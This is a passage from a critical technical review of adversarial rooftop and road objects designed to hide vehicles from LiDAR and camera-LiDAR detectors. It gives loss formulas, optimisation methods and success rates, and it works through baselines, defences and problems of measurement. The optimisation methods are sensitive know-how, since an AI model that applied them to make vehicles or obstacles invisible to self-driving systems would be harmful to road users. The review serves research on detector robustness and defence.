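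The worst cell in the table is the side-on view within 10 metres, but its rate of 0% comes from only 20 cars. If the true rate were 14%, a sample of 20 would still contain no misses about 5% of the time. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 900 independent cars and about 18 points with 30. A grid with many cells therefore needs far more data than a single average. Lyu and colleagues recorded 150 samples of the real car for each paint or texture, at various angles and distances. Spread evenly over 36 cells, that would be about four samples per cell.

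Each cell also needs its own clean baseline, because the detector misses some cars even with bare roofs. In the side-on cell beyond 30 metres, it misses 20 of the 50 cars with bare roofs and 40 when they carry the optimised object, so the 80% miss rate overstates the object's effect. Of the 30 cars the detector finds with bare roofs, the optimised object hides 20 (67%) and the sphere hides 15 (50%), an excess of 17 percentage points.

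A clean baseline is easy to produce in a simulator. *PADetBench* (2024), a simulated benchmark of 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors, gives this as one of its main arguments for simulation, since strictly aligned images are hard to capture outdoors. Lyu and colleagues had to record their real car separately for each finish, so small differences in position or light between recordings could have changed whether the detector found the car, regardless of the texture.

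### Missed frames in a row

All the rates so far count each frame as a separate trial. A driving system receives frames in sequence, and one missed frame between two good ones may do little harm. Five misses in a row are more serious, because at ten frames a second they last half a second, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres.

At a miss rate of 50%, the chance that the detector misses the car in five given frames in a row depends on how correlated the misses are. If they are independent, the chance is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If they are fully correlated, the detector misses the car throughout half of all approaches and never in the rest, so the chance is 50%. Real driving should fall in between, because the viewpoint changes little from one frame to the next. If each miss had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of five in a row would be 33%.

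The gap between independent and fully correlated frames depends on the length of the approach and on how many consecutive misses count as dangerous. Over 20 frames, the chance of at least five misses in a row is 25% if the frames are independent and 50% if they are fully correlated. The chance of missing all 20 is less than one in a million for independent frames and still 50% for fully correlated ones.

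Researchers can't determine this from the grid either, because it doesn't show results for individual cars from one distance to the next. They have to record consecutive missed detections over each car's whole approach.

Tu and colleagues counted each car in each scene as a separate sample, so their conclusion that the attack will "consistently cause target vehicles to disappear" goes beyond what they measured if "consistently" means from frame to frame. Cheng and colleagues came closer with simulated driving scenarios, including one in which the sensor vehicle follows another car, intended to test persistent perception. But they summarised each scenario by its AP, which doesn't show whether the misses were scattered or consecutive.

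### What papers report

Khan and colleagues' April 2026 review covers 48 studies chosen from 124 candidates. Its main table lists each study's sensor, the attacker's goal and knowledge, the dataset, the simulator and the conditions of any real-world test. The table has no column for the success measure, the IoU threshold or the use of a control object, so readers can't tell from it how many studies subtracted the effect of an ordinary object, or whether any two of their success rates are comparable.

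Of the 17 studies of LiDAR attacks in the table, 14 used KITTI or its offshoot SemanticKITTI. This makes their results somewhat easier to compare, but it also means that many of the averages come from the same streets and a similar mix of viewpoints.

Khan and colleagues criticise the field for "short-term evaluation bias", meaning that researchers study immediate errors and neglect attacks that degrade a sensor gradually over months or years. The review does not address runs of missed frames, which are a separate problem. Its own demonstration is a simulated attack that adds a false pedestrian. It presents one representative scene with a confidence score of 0.74 and gives no success rate.

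For its success rate to be comparable with others, a paper needs to state:

- which cars the rate covers, and which ones the researchers excluded;
- what counts as a detection, including the overlap or distance threshold, the use of flat or three-dimensional boxes, and the confidence cut-off;
- how many cars the detector finds with no object, with a control object and with the optimised object, and how closely the control matches in size and position;
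- for any rate based on AP, the values before and after, and how many cars in each scene carry the object;
- the success rate, the number of samples and the clean baseline for each range of distances and angles;
- the frame rate, and how often the detector misses the same car several times in a row.

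## Rooftop shapes that hide cars from LiDAR detectors

Tu and colleagues designed their rooftop object by placing a simulated sphere on thousands of recorded cars and reshaping it until a detector missed most of them. They reported a success rate of 80%. Five years later, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the method, tried it on five detectors and measured much smaller effects.

### Building the object in simulation

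A roof is easy for a sensor to see. It is also a convenient place for an object because gravity holds the object there and it doesn't get in the way of adjacent traffic.

The object is a mesh, a closed surface made of flat triangles. It begins as a sphere with 162 corner points and 320 triangles, and the optimisation moves each corner separately:

$$v_i = R\,(v_i^0 + \Delta v_i) + t$$

Here $v_i^0$ is the starting position of corner $i$, $\Delta v_i$ is its displacement, $R$ rotates the whole mesh, and $t$ shifts it. Each corner must stay within 70 centimetres of the centre lengthwise and sideways, and within 50 centimetres vertically, so the object can be up to 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre high. It can shift up to 10 centimetres horizontally but not vertically, because vertical movement would sink it into the roof or leave it floating above.

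Tu and colleagues chose a mesh because a grid of small cubes would need far more memory for the same detail. It also let them calculate exactly where a laser beam meets each triangle, and how that point moves when one of the triangle's corners moves.

To find the object's points, they simulate rays with the same angular spacing as the LiDAR that recorded the scene. Each ray that hits the mesh adds one point to the recorded point cloud. As they describe it, this step only adds points, so the simulated scan still includes any recorded points from surfaces that a real object would have blocked. Cao and colleagues deleted such points behind their cube. The resulting error in the simulated scan may be small for an object on a roof, where much of the background is sky.

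KITTI's labels give a box for each car but don't mark the roof. To locate it, Tu and colleagues used a library of digital car models to build one model whose shape depends on a few numbers. For each car, they adjusted those numbers until the model's surface was as close as possible to the recorded points. They treated the top 20 centimetres of the fitted model as the roof and placed the object at its centre.

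*A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) points out that all of this was done in software. In *AE-Morpher*, a later paper on making adversarial objects more robust, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues still describe deceiving LiDAR detectors in the physical world as challenging.

### Suppressing every overlapping box

Because a single surviving box can reveal the car, Tu and colleagues define the loss over all relevant boxes:

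$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{(y,s) \in \mathcal{Y}} -\,\mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1 - s)$$

In this formula, $y$ is a proposed box, $s$ is its confidence and $y^*$ is the true box. The set $\mathcal{Y}$ contains every box whose confidence and IoU with the true box are both above 0.1. Each term shrinks to zero as the confidence falls, and boxes that fit the car well get more weight.

Suppose the detector proposes two good boxes for a car. The first has a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8, and contributes 1.84 to the loss. The second has a confidence of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.75, and contributes 0.69. If reshaping the object lowers the first box's confidence to 0.3, that box's contribution drops to 0.29, but the detector still finds the car with the second box. The second box now accounts for about 70% of the remaining loss, so further reshaping mostly targets it.

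Tu and colleagues lowered the detector's confidence instead of shifting its bounding boxes because they considered missed detections the most serious error. Cheng and colleagues later compared the two approaches and found that lowering confidence generally did more damage.

A second term keeps the surface smooth. It adds up the squared distance between each corner and the average position of its immediate neighbours, so a spike that sticks out from the surface raises the loss:

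$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_i \Big\| v_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} v_j \Big\|^2$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of corner $i$, and $\lambda$ controls how much smoothness matters. Tu and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.001$. Cheng and colleagues argue that limits on size and roughness don't adequately capture whether an object is physically feasible.

### One shape for thousands of cars

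Tu and colleagues made the object universal by putting the same mesh on cars throughout the KITTI training data and judging each change to the mesh by its average effect. A dent that helps to hide one car but exposes several others raises the average loss, so the optimisation tends to remove it. The same mesh, simulated rays and loss would work just as well for designing an object for a single car in a single scene.

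When the detector's calculations are smooth, the designer can compute how a small movement of each corner would change the loss, and move all the corners in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work with PIXOR because each cell in its input is either occupied or empty. Tu and colleagues made a second version, PIXOR (density), in which each cell holds a number that rises with more points nearby, so that small movements of a point change the input gradually.

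For detectors that don't allow this calculation, they used a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 16 candidate meshes and scores each by its average loss over many cars. The best mesh survives unchanged, and new meshes replace the other 15. Each new mesh combines the corner positions of two earlier ones, and meshes with better scores are more likely to be chosen as parents. Some new meshes also get small random changes. The search uses only the detector's outputs, but it needs a great many of them.

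On PIXOR (density), where both gradient-based and evolutionary approaches are possible, the two lowered recall by almost the same amount. The resulting shapes may still differ, since Cao and colleagues, who also tried both approaches, found that their gradient-based objects were much smoother than the evolved ones.

### Success on four detectors

Tu and colleagues evolved a separate object against each of four detectors, using versions of the detectors that do not use the strength of the laser reflection. They then tested every object on every detector with held-out KITTI cars. The table gives the share of cars detected without the object that each detector missed with it, at an IoU threshold of 0.7 measured from above.

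| Detector tested | Object for PIXOR | Object for PIXOR (density) | Object for PointRCNN | Object for PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 66.4% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| PIXOR (density) | 66.0% | 80.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| PointRCNN | 20.1% | 20.0% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| PointPillars | 8.2% | 7.7% | 20.5% | 57.5% |

The headline figure of 80% applies to the two versions of PIXOR. The same method hid 57.5% of cars from PointPillars and 32.3% from PointRCNN. Tu and colleagues suggest that PointRCNN is harder to attack because it proposes a box at each point, which leaves far more boxes to suppress.

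To test whether the form of the input matters, they replaced PIXOR's occupied-or-empty cells with PointPillars' learned columns and left the rest of the network unchanged. This made the detector significantly more robust. Their explanation is that a detector copes better with rooftop objects if it processes individual points before merging all heights into one flat map.

The PIXOR objects hid about 8% of cars from PointPillars, but a plain sphere might have hidden as many, since Tu and colleagues give no success rate for one on that detector. The PointPillars object transferred best to other detectors. It hid at least 28% of cars from every detector, and on PointRCNN it came within four percentage points of the object designed for that detector.

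Adversarial objects can transfer better in one direction than the other, even between near-identical detectors. An object designed against one copy of PIXOR hid only 54% of cars from a second copy, while an object designed against the second copy hid 73.5% from the first. That was slightly more than the 72.1% it hid from the second copy itself. The first copy was evidently easier to fool, so a high transfer rate can reflect a detector that is easy to fool as well as a good design.

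### Couches, canoes and chairs

A freely deformed sphere on a car roof would look odd to a passer-by, so Tu and colleagues also optimised the shapes of furniture and sports equipment. A separate object-recognition network still gave the correct class a score of at least 92% for every altered object.

Every rate in the next table is for PIXOR. The last two columns give the results after Tu and colleagues retrained the detector as a defence.

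| Object on the roof | Unmodified | Optimised | Optimised, random-mesh training | Optimised, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | no figure | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

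The couch provides better evidence for the effect of optimisation than the free shape does, because its control is almost the same size and shape. Optimisation added 45 percentage points for the couch, about 33 each for the canoe and cabinet, and 29 for the table. It added only 13 for the bike, perhaps because few laser beams hit its thin frame.

Size alone does not explain these differences. The canoe is 3.5 metres long, about twice the length of the couch. It hid slightly more cars than the couch when both were unmodified, but fewer after both were optimised.

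The results in the unmodified column are also worrying. An ordinary couch on the roof made PIXOR miss nearly a quarter of the cars it had found before, so a driver moving house could cause the same error unintentionally. Tu and colleagues write that a random object on the roof causes only a small drop in detection, which was true of their starting sphere on PIXOR (density) but not of the couch.

### Training detectors on random rooftop objects

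Tu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training data, in which cars rarely carry anything on the roof. Their simpler defence was to put a randomly generated closed shape on one car in each training scene. The detector then learned from many cars with odd loads that were not designed to fool it.

Their stronger defence, adversarial training, alternates between making one small improvement to an adversarial object and one to the detector, because designing a finished object after every change to the detector would take too long. They restarted the object from a new random shape every 30 rounds.

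They then optimised a new free shape against each retrained detector, because a low success rate with the old object might only have meant that it no longer matched the detector's weaknesses. The success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4% after retraining with random shapes and to 10.8% after adversarial training. The new shapes hid fewer cars from the retrained detectors than an ordinary couch had hidden from the original.

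The defence barely changed PIXOR's detection accuracy in normal driving scenes. Its average precision (AP) on KITTI was 74.4% originally, 74.9% after training with random shapes and 74.0% after adversarial training.

The canoe remained the most effective object against both retrained detectors, and still hid nearly a fifth of the cars. The random training shapes were probably rarely as long as a canoe. If so, the defence only covers the range of loads used in training.

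Tu and colleagues tested these defences only on PIXOR. The remaining rates come from one search method, and a better one might hide more cars. Retraining also has to happen before the detector is used, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues work on defences that operate during driving in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*.

### The 2025 re-examination

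Cheng and colleagues tested rooftop objects on five detectors. PointPillars and SECOND produce their boxes in a single stage, while PointRCNN, Voxel R-CNN and PV-RCNN propose boxes first and refine them in a second stage. SECOND and Voxel R-CNN divide space into voxels, and PV-RCNN combines voxels with individual points. PointPillars and PointRCNN also appear in the 2020 paper.

The next table shows attack success on KITTI, measured as the relative drop in average precision (AP), first for boxes scored in bird's-eye view and then for boxes scored in 3D. The last column gives results for the better of two losses that Cheng and colleagues proposed.

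| Detector | Plain sphere | 2020 method | Better 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1% / 26.3% | 12.2% / 36.3% | 23.6% / 44.3% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% / 15.3% | 15.5% / 22.4% | 26.7% / 37.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% / 21.5% | 2.3% / 7.0% | 14.0% / 32.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% / 11.2% | 13.1% / 21.5% | 15.0% / 29.8% |
| SECOND | 1.3% / 9.6% | 3.3% / 12.7% | 7.8% / 17.5% |

PointPillars had a bird's-eye-view AP of 86.8% when car roofs were bare. The sphere reduced it to about 80.6%, the 2020 method to 76.2% and the best new object to 66.3%. Optimising an object with the 2020 method therefore lowered AP by only about 4 points more than the sphere did.

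The 2020 method made the sphere less harmful to PV-RCNN. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why. The reshaping may have shrunk the object, and they found that larger objects generally do more damage. The optimisation may also have lowered the confidence of first-stage boxes, with the second stage then recovering the cars.

The new losses multiply each box's IoU by its confidence, or by the raw score from which the detector calculates the confidence. Cheng and colleagues proposed them because the logarithm in the older loss works badly in the second stage of a detector, where the confidence of a good box is often close to 1. Objects optimized with either new loss beat the sphere on all five detectors on KITTI.

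The advantage often disappeared in another setting. Cheng and colleagues took the objects they had designed on KITTI and put them on cars in simulated CARLA scans:

| Detector | Plain sphere | 2020 method | Better 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 33.5% / 48.3% | 35.8% / 50.8% | 46.0% / 61.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 37.9% / 41.2% | 25.4% / 27.9% | 37.6% / 40.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 29.1% / 32.0% | 27.3% / 29.6% | 29.0% / 32.0% |
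| SECOND | 43.9% / 47.0% | 38.8% / 41.3% | 43.0% / 46.1% |

On CARLA, the plain sphere matched or beat every optimised object against PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND. The change from KITTI was clearest for Voxel R-CNN. On KITTI, the best object reduced its AP by 15% from above and the sphere by 1%, but on CARLA both reduced it by 29%. The objects still lowered AP substantially on CARLA, but optimising their design had no measurable benefit against these three detectors.

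Optimisation did help against PointRCNN. Against PointPillars, the 2020 method reduced AP measured from above by 60%, and one of the new losses reduced it by 68%.

The sphere lowered SECOND's AP by 1.3% on KITTI but by 43.9% on CARLA. One likely reason is that the detectors were trained on real scans and were less robust on simulated ones.

The labels also differ because the CARLA data came without suitable boxes. Cheng and colleagues ran each detector on the clean scans and treated its boxes as the truth wherever they matched points labelled as cars. The test measures how much an object changes the detector's output, and each detector has its own set of "true" cars, so the CARLA percentages are not directly comparable with the KITTI ones.

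### Why the results are so far below 80%

Cheng and colleagues did not test PIXOR, so their results can't be used to check the 80%. The only detectors tested in both papers are PointPillars and PointRCNN. For PointPillars, scored in bird's-eye view at an IoU threshold of 0.7, the 2020 paper reports 57.5% and the 2025 paper reports 12.2%. For PointRCNN, the figures are 32.3% and 15.5%.

Part of the gap may come from the different measures. If an object lowers the confidence of a correct box from 0.9 to 0.2, a per-car count with a cut-off of 0.5 records a missed car. AP has no such cut-off, so it may hardly change if few false boxes have confidences above 0.2. A method designed to lower confidence could therefore look much more effective by Tu and colleagues' count than by Cheng and colleagues' AP. False boxes would have the opposite effect. Neither paper reports both measures for the same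 object, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The optimisation differed too. Tu and colleagues used the genetic algorithm against PointPillars and PointRCNN, whereas Cheng and colleagues' version of the 2020 method used gradients and the Adam optimiser. In a separate comparison, Cheng and colleagues combined the 2020 loss with plain gradient descent. The fall in PointPillars' AP from above was then 25.5%, about twice the 12.2% they report for the 2020 method and slightly more than either of their new losses achieved. The 12.2% figure therefore seems to reflect the choice of optimiser more than a defect in the original loss.

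They also had to rebuild the roof-fitting step because its code was unavailable, and they used a different collection of car models. Their simulation kept only the ten highest laser beams, which probably matters little except for nearby cars, since the lower beams mostly hit the bodywork or the road.

The studies also differ in how they treat reflectivity, the strength of the returning laser pulse. Cheng and colleagues set it to zero for every point so that only shape could affect the result. If their pre-trained detectors had learned to use reflectivity, this removed information they relied on. Tu and colleagues avoided this problem by using detector versions that never received reflectivity.

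The 80% figure is best read as a result for PIXOR on simulated KITTI scenes, with boxes scored from above. In that setting, optimisation has a large effect, as the optimised couch shows when compared with the unmodified one. The figure can't be used as an estimate for LiDAR detectors in general, because Tu and colleagues' results range from 32% to 81% even when each object is tested on the detector it was designed for.

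### Transfer, with the sphere as a baseline

Cheng and colleagues' transfer results are easier to interpret than the earlier ones because they include the sphere for comparison. An object designed against Voxel R-CNN lowered PointPillars' bird's-eye-view AP by 7.1% and PointRCNN's by 10.0%. The sphere lowered them by 7.1% and 10.2%, so the designed object had no advantage over the sphere on either detector.

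Some designs transferred between detectors. One object designed against PointRCNN reduced PointPillars' 3D AP by 57%, whereas the better of the new objects designed for PointPillars reduced it by only 44%. Objects that covered a larger area when viewed from above consistently transferred better under top-down scoring. This suggests that the transfer is partly due to the object's footprint, which could be tested with a control object of the same size.

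They also tried a black-box attack that takes the direction of each change from one detector and keeps the change only if it also lowers the loss on the target detector. With PointPillars as the guide, the object lowered Voxel R-CNN's bird's-eye-view AP by 1.3%, against 1.2% for the sphere. With PV-RCNN as the guide, the object's effect on PointPillars again equaled the sphere's. PointRCNN was a better guide, and the object made with it lowered PointPillars' AP by up to 17.5%.

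*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested attacks that edit the data directly, using the nuScenes and Waymo datasets, and found a related split between detectors. Shifting points harmed large, high-capacity detectors most, while pillar-based detectors were more sensitive to injected features. The paper's black-box attack typically lowered performance by less than 2.6%.

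With pedestrians, adding objects lowered detection across more LiDAR detectors than altering the pedestrian's shape did. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *ObjVanish* that varying a single pedestrian's attributes did not generalise across six detectors. In one simulated scene, changing the pedestrian's structure cut IA-SSD's detection rate from 84% to 23% but left VoxelNeXt's at 83%. When the pedestrian carried other objects, such as boxes or umbrellas, detection fell to between 10% and 38% across all six detectors and three scenes.

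Li, Wang and colleagues also report a success rate of 79% for their version of Tu and colleagues' method on PointRCNN. This does not confirm the original headline result, because it is for pedestrians, and an attack counted as successful if the detector produced no box or one with an IoU below 0.1. The 32% that Tu and colleagues measured on PointRCNN is for cars, with an IoU threshold of 0.7.

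## Rooftop objects that hide cars from combined camera and LiDAR detectors

Self-driving systems such as Baidu's Apollo combine cameras with LiDAR, partly so that one sensor can make up for the other's mistakes. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, explain that this also serves as a defence, on the assumption that an attacker is unlikely to fool every sensor at once and the system can rely on whichever one still works. To hide its host car from such a system, a rooftop object has to fool both sensors.

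### One object, two recordings

The LiDAR points depend on the object's shape. The camera pixels depend on its shape and its colours, because shape determines the outline and the shading. If $V$ stands for the positions of the mesh's corners and $C$ for its colours, the designer of a universal object looks for

$$\min_{V,\,C}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[L\big(F(P(V, s),\ I(V, C, s))\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the simulated point cloud, $I$ is the simulated image and $F$ is the detector. Changing $C$ alters only the image, while changing $V$ alters both. A dent that weakens the LiDAR evidence may make the car easier to detect in the image, and the designer can't give each sensor a different shape. The formula leaves out the strength of the laser return, which can depend on colour.

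Attacks on a single sensor don't solve the problem of fooling the camera and LiDAR together. Cao and colleagues point out that a sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects the point cloud, and that nobody had shown that the laser pulses used to spoof LiDAR also fool camera detectors. Combining stickers with laser pulses would require precise timing.

The camera image and the LiDAR point cloud also have to be consistent with each other. The two sensors sit at different places on the vehicle, so a simulator has to show the same object from two slightly different positions. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, criticise an earlier attack that altered images and point clouds independently, because there may be no single object that could produce both changes.

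### Two detectors, two ways of optimising

Abdelfattah and colleagues attacked the cascaded detector Frustum PointNets in their first paper and added the fusion detector EPNet in their second. They deformed a spherical mesh, much as in the earlier LiDAR work, but also gave each of its 162 corners a colour and blended the colours across each triangle. The optimisation adjusts 486 numbers for shape and 486 for colour. Blending prevents the abrupt pixel-by-pixel patterns that are common in attacks on images.

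A separate object was designed for each detector using KITTI's training frames and tested on the validation frames, so the results cover unseen scenes.

Frustum PointNets contains two separate networks, so the group optimised the object in two stages. They first shaped the mesh to attack the LiDAR network, which decides whether each point in the frustum belongs to the car. Their loss lowers $m$, the highest score of any point that the network labels as car:

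$$\mathcal{L} = -\log(1 - m)\,\mathrm{IoU}(y^*, \hat{y})$$

The first factor rises with the score of the most confident point, from 0.69 at a score of 0.5 to 3.0 at 0.95. The second factor is the overlap between the true box and the predicted one. The group tried several ways of attacking the LiDAR stage and found that this one worked best.

They then kept the shape fixed and optimised the colours against YOLOv3, the image network that draws the 2D boxes. They therefore never optimised the shape against YOLOv3, even though the shape affects the photograph.

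EPNet gives each proposed box one confidence score based on both sensors, so the group could optimise shape and colour together. They lowered the average confidence of all proposals scoring above 0.1, again weighted by overlap with the true box.

### How much a plain sphere explains

The next table shows average precision (AP) in bird's-eye view on easy, moderate and hard cars, and the attack success rate. "LiDAR only" means the group optimised the object for its effect on the point cloud, and "image only" means they optimised its colours.

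| Object | Frustum PointNets AP | Success | EPNet AP | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 / 85.1 / 81.0 | – | 95.9 / 88.8 / 88.5 | – |
| Plain grey sphere | 52.8 / 51.5 / 48.2 | 24.4% | 94.7 / 87.5 / 84.6 | 5.5% |
| LiDAR only | 37.4 / 37.8 / 39.1 | 34.2% | 93.9 / 87.0 / 82.6 | 5.9% |
| Image only | 50.7 / 36.2 / 31.1 | 42.8% | 38.0 / 41.3 / 37.3 | 48.6% |
| LiDAR and image | 29.0 / 23.5 / 19.7 | 55.6% | 22.1 / 25.6 / 22.6 | 63.2% |

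The full object hid slightly more than half the cars from both detectors, but the sphere accounts for very different shares of the effect:

| Measure | Effect of full object | Effect of sphere | Sphere's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum PointNets, easy AP | 62.1 points | 38.4 points | 62% |
| Frustum PointNets, moderate AP | 61.6 points | 33.6 points | 55% |
| Frustum PointNets, hard AP | 61.3 points | 32.8 points | 53% |
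| Frustum PointNets, success rate | 55.6% | 24.4% | 44% |
| EPNet, easy AP | 73.9 points | 1.2 points | 2% |
| EPNet, moderate AP | 63.2 points | 1.4 points | 2% |
| EPNet, hard AP | 65.9 points | 3.9 points | 6% |
| EPNet, success rate | 63.2% | 5.5% | 9% |

Excluding the sphere's effect, optimisation accounts for 31 percentage points of the success rate on Frustum PointNets and 58 on EPNet, although the raw success rates make the detectors appear about equally vulnerable.

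Abdelfattah and colleagues attribute the sphere's effect to how Frustum PointNets is trained. Its LiDAR network trains on narrow regions that just enclose a car, so the training data rarely includes anything on a roof. The sphere's added points often make the network predict a box with the wrong size or position, which fails the 0.7 overlap threshold.

The single-sensor results for Frustum PointNets come from artificial conditions. The group added the object to only the camera image or only the LiDAR scan, and in the LiDAR-only test they supplied the true 2D boxes instead of YOLOv3's. They don't say which boxes they used with the sphere. If they used the true ones, the sphere might have hidden more cars in a test of the complete detector, and less of the attack's success would then be due to optimisation.

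If the two stages failed independently, success rates of 34.2% and 42.8% would give a combined rate of 62%. The full object's rate was 55.6%, so the stages probably tend to fail on the same cars.

### The source of the 73% figure

*Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models*, the group's first paper, gives two different summaries of its main result. The abstract reports that the object reduced the detector's ability to detect a car by "nearly 73%". The introduction reports a fall in AP from 86% to 28% under easy conditions, which is a relative drop of 67%. The paper's results table explains the difference:

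| Difficulty | AP without object | AP with object | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85.66% | 27.50% | 67.9% |
| Moderate | 83.62% | 22.67% | 72.9% |
| Hard | 76.23% | 19.21% | 74.8% |

The 73% is the relative fall in AP in the moderate row, not the share of cars that disappeared. The second paper has a similar relative drop at moderate difficulty, 72%, but its per-car success rate is 55.6%. In that paper, a plain sphere also lowers moderate AP by 40% in relative terms. The first paper has no sphere control, so its 73% includes any effect that an ordinary object of the same size would have had.

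The first paper also describes the drop from the LiDAR attack alone as "nearly 45%". This seems to mean percentage points, since moderate AP fell by 45.8 points, a relative drop of 55%. The two headline percentages are therefore probably on different scales.

The LiDAR-only APs are identical to two decimal places in the two papers, but the clean and image-only APs differ. The second paper calculates AP from 40 recall levels, following KITTI's newer rules, and its LiDAR-only row may have been copied from the first paper without recalculation. If so, the AP comparison between the LiDAR-only attack and the sphere is unreliable for Frustum PointNets.

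### Why images carry most of the effect on EPNet

Optimising the object's shape for LiDAR hid 5.9% of cars from EPNet, compared with 5.5% for the sphere. Optimising only the sphere's colours hid 48.6%. Shape made a larger difference when combined with colour, raising the rate to 63.2%.

Some of those last 15 percentage points may come from the image rather than from LiDAR. The image-only object kept the original sphere's shape, whereas the combined object could grow larger than the sphere and so show more of its colours to the camera. The group could have separated the two effects by giving the detector an image of the combined object and a point cloud of the sphere.

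EPNet's design helps explain why colour matters so much. The detector attaches image features to every LiDAR point, including those on the car's doors and bonnet. Each feature depends on a patch of surrounding pixels, so colours on the roof can affect the features attached to points elsewhere on the car. By contrast, extra LiDAR points on the roof don't change the positions of the car's own points.

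Abdelfattah and colleagues give two further reasons: image features are known to be fragile, and EPNet, like PointRCNN, produces too many proposals for a LiDAR attack to suppress easily. They think the camera features also protect EPNet against attacks on the point cloud alone. The 2020 rooftop object's 32% success rate against the LiDAR-only PointRCNN fits this explanation, but the two studies used different search methods and object sizes.

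Frustum PointNets is vulnerable through images for a simpler reason, which is that it can only detect cars its image network has found. Even so, its image-only AP was 51% on easy cars and 31% on hard ones. The first paper attributes the relatively good result on easy cars to training with randomly shifted and resized 2D boxes.

### The same detector with and without a camera

In a more direct comparison, Tu and colleagues (2021) attacked MMF, a fusion detector that draws boxes in bird's-eye view, and a LiDAR-only version of it. They tested the attacks on 12,284 vehicles from KITTI and 77,818 from Xenith, a larger dataset that a fleet of self-driving cars recorded in North American cities.

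Their mesh also started as a sphere with 162 vertices, but it had a 5 by 5 grid of colour samples on each triangle and could grow to 1.6 metres across and 1 metre high. They handled occlusion more carefully than Abdelfattah's group. They removed recorded LiDAR points behind the object and estimated a depth for every image pixel so that nearer things could cover the object.

The table shows the share of previously detected vehicles that went missing at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

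| Detector and object | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-only detector, optimised shape | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Fusion detector, random shape and colours | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Fusion detector, optimised through LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Fusion detector, optimised through the image | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Fusion detector, optimised through both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

In the single-sensor tests, Tu and colleagues still placed the object in both the camera and LiDAR data but optimised it through only one branch of the network. Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through LiDAR, cutting that attack's success rate on KITTI from 32% to 8%. When the attack used both branches, the fusion detector was about as vulnerable as the LiDAR-only one on KITTI and much more vulnerable on Xenith. The camera therefore helps against attacks optimised only through LiDAR, but it also gives attackers a more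 effective way to fool the detector.

A random object is a good control because it has irregular colours and an irregular shape. Subtracting its effect leaves 27 percentage points on KITTI and 38 on Xenith. Both are well below the 58 points on EPNet, even though Tu and colleagues allowed a larger object, so the high success rate against EPNet shouldn't be generalised to all fusion detectors. Abdelfattah and colleagues argue that their results are easier to extend because EPNet is open-source and outputs three-dimensional boxes, whereas MMF was not publicly available.

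Tu and colleagues call their object universal because they optimised one mesh over all the vehicles in a dataset. They don't mention a separate set of test scenes in the main text, so their evidence of universality is weaker than that of Abdelfattah and colleagues. The attack was also much less effective when an object was transferred to a different dataset. The object optimised on KITTI hid 14.2% of vehicles in Xenith, and the one optimised on Xenith hid 12.6% in KITTI, only 7 to 9 percentage points more than random objects did. Tu and colleagues suggest that differences in image resolution and hardware contributed to the drop.

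Their loss also rewarded false boxes. The finished object produced at least one new false box in 4.4% of KITTI attacks and 11.8% of Xenith attacks, sometimes far from the host car. The detector projects image features into three-dimensional space, and points far apart on the road can be close together in the image. Corrupted features from the roof can therefore be attached to LiDAR points well behind the car. Small timing differences between the camera and the rotating LiDAR make such mismatches more likely.

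Retraining reduced missed vehicles more than false boxes. On Xenith, adversarial training combined with a method that cleans up image features cut the rate of missed vehicles from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the false-box rate only from 11.8% to 7.5%. AP on ordinary scenes fell by less than a point. JPEG compression, which removes fine image detail, had almost no effect on missed vehicles, perhaps because a universal object has to work at many sizes and angles and so can't depend on fine detail.

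*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for cameras and radar. Across five fusion designs, altered images caused severe losses, while altered radar data had smaller effects. The tests changed the sensor data directly, without using a physical object.

*SABER* (2025), a paper on attacking multi-camera detectors, credits the rooftop studies with showing how efficient image-based attacks are, but criticises them for changing the car's geometry and being limited to a single view. The second criticism is fair if "view" means one forward camera, but that camera recorded host cars from many directions.

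### Objects in the road that hide themselves

Cao and colleagues' 2021 attack, MSF-ADV, instead makes an object in the middle of the lane, such as a traffic cone, undetectable to both sensors so that a vehicle drives into it. The researchers changed only the object's shape, because altered colours would look suspicious and be hard to print accurately.

Cao and colleagues tested detectors from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Both systems run separate networks for the camera and the LiDAR and combine the results with fixed rules. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no combination rule could recover it.

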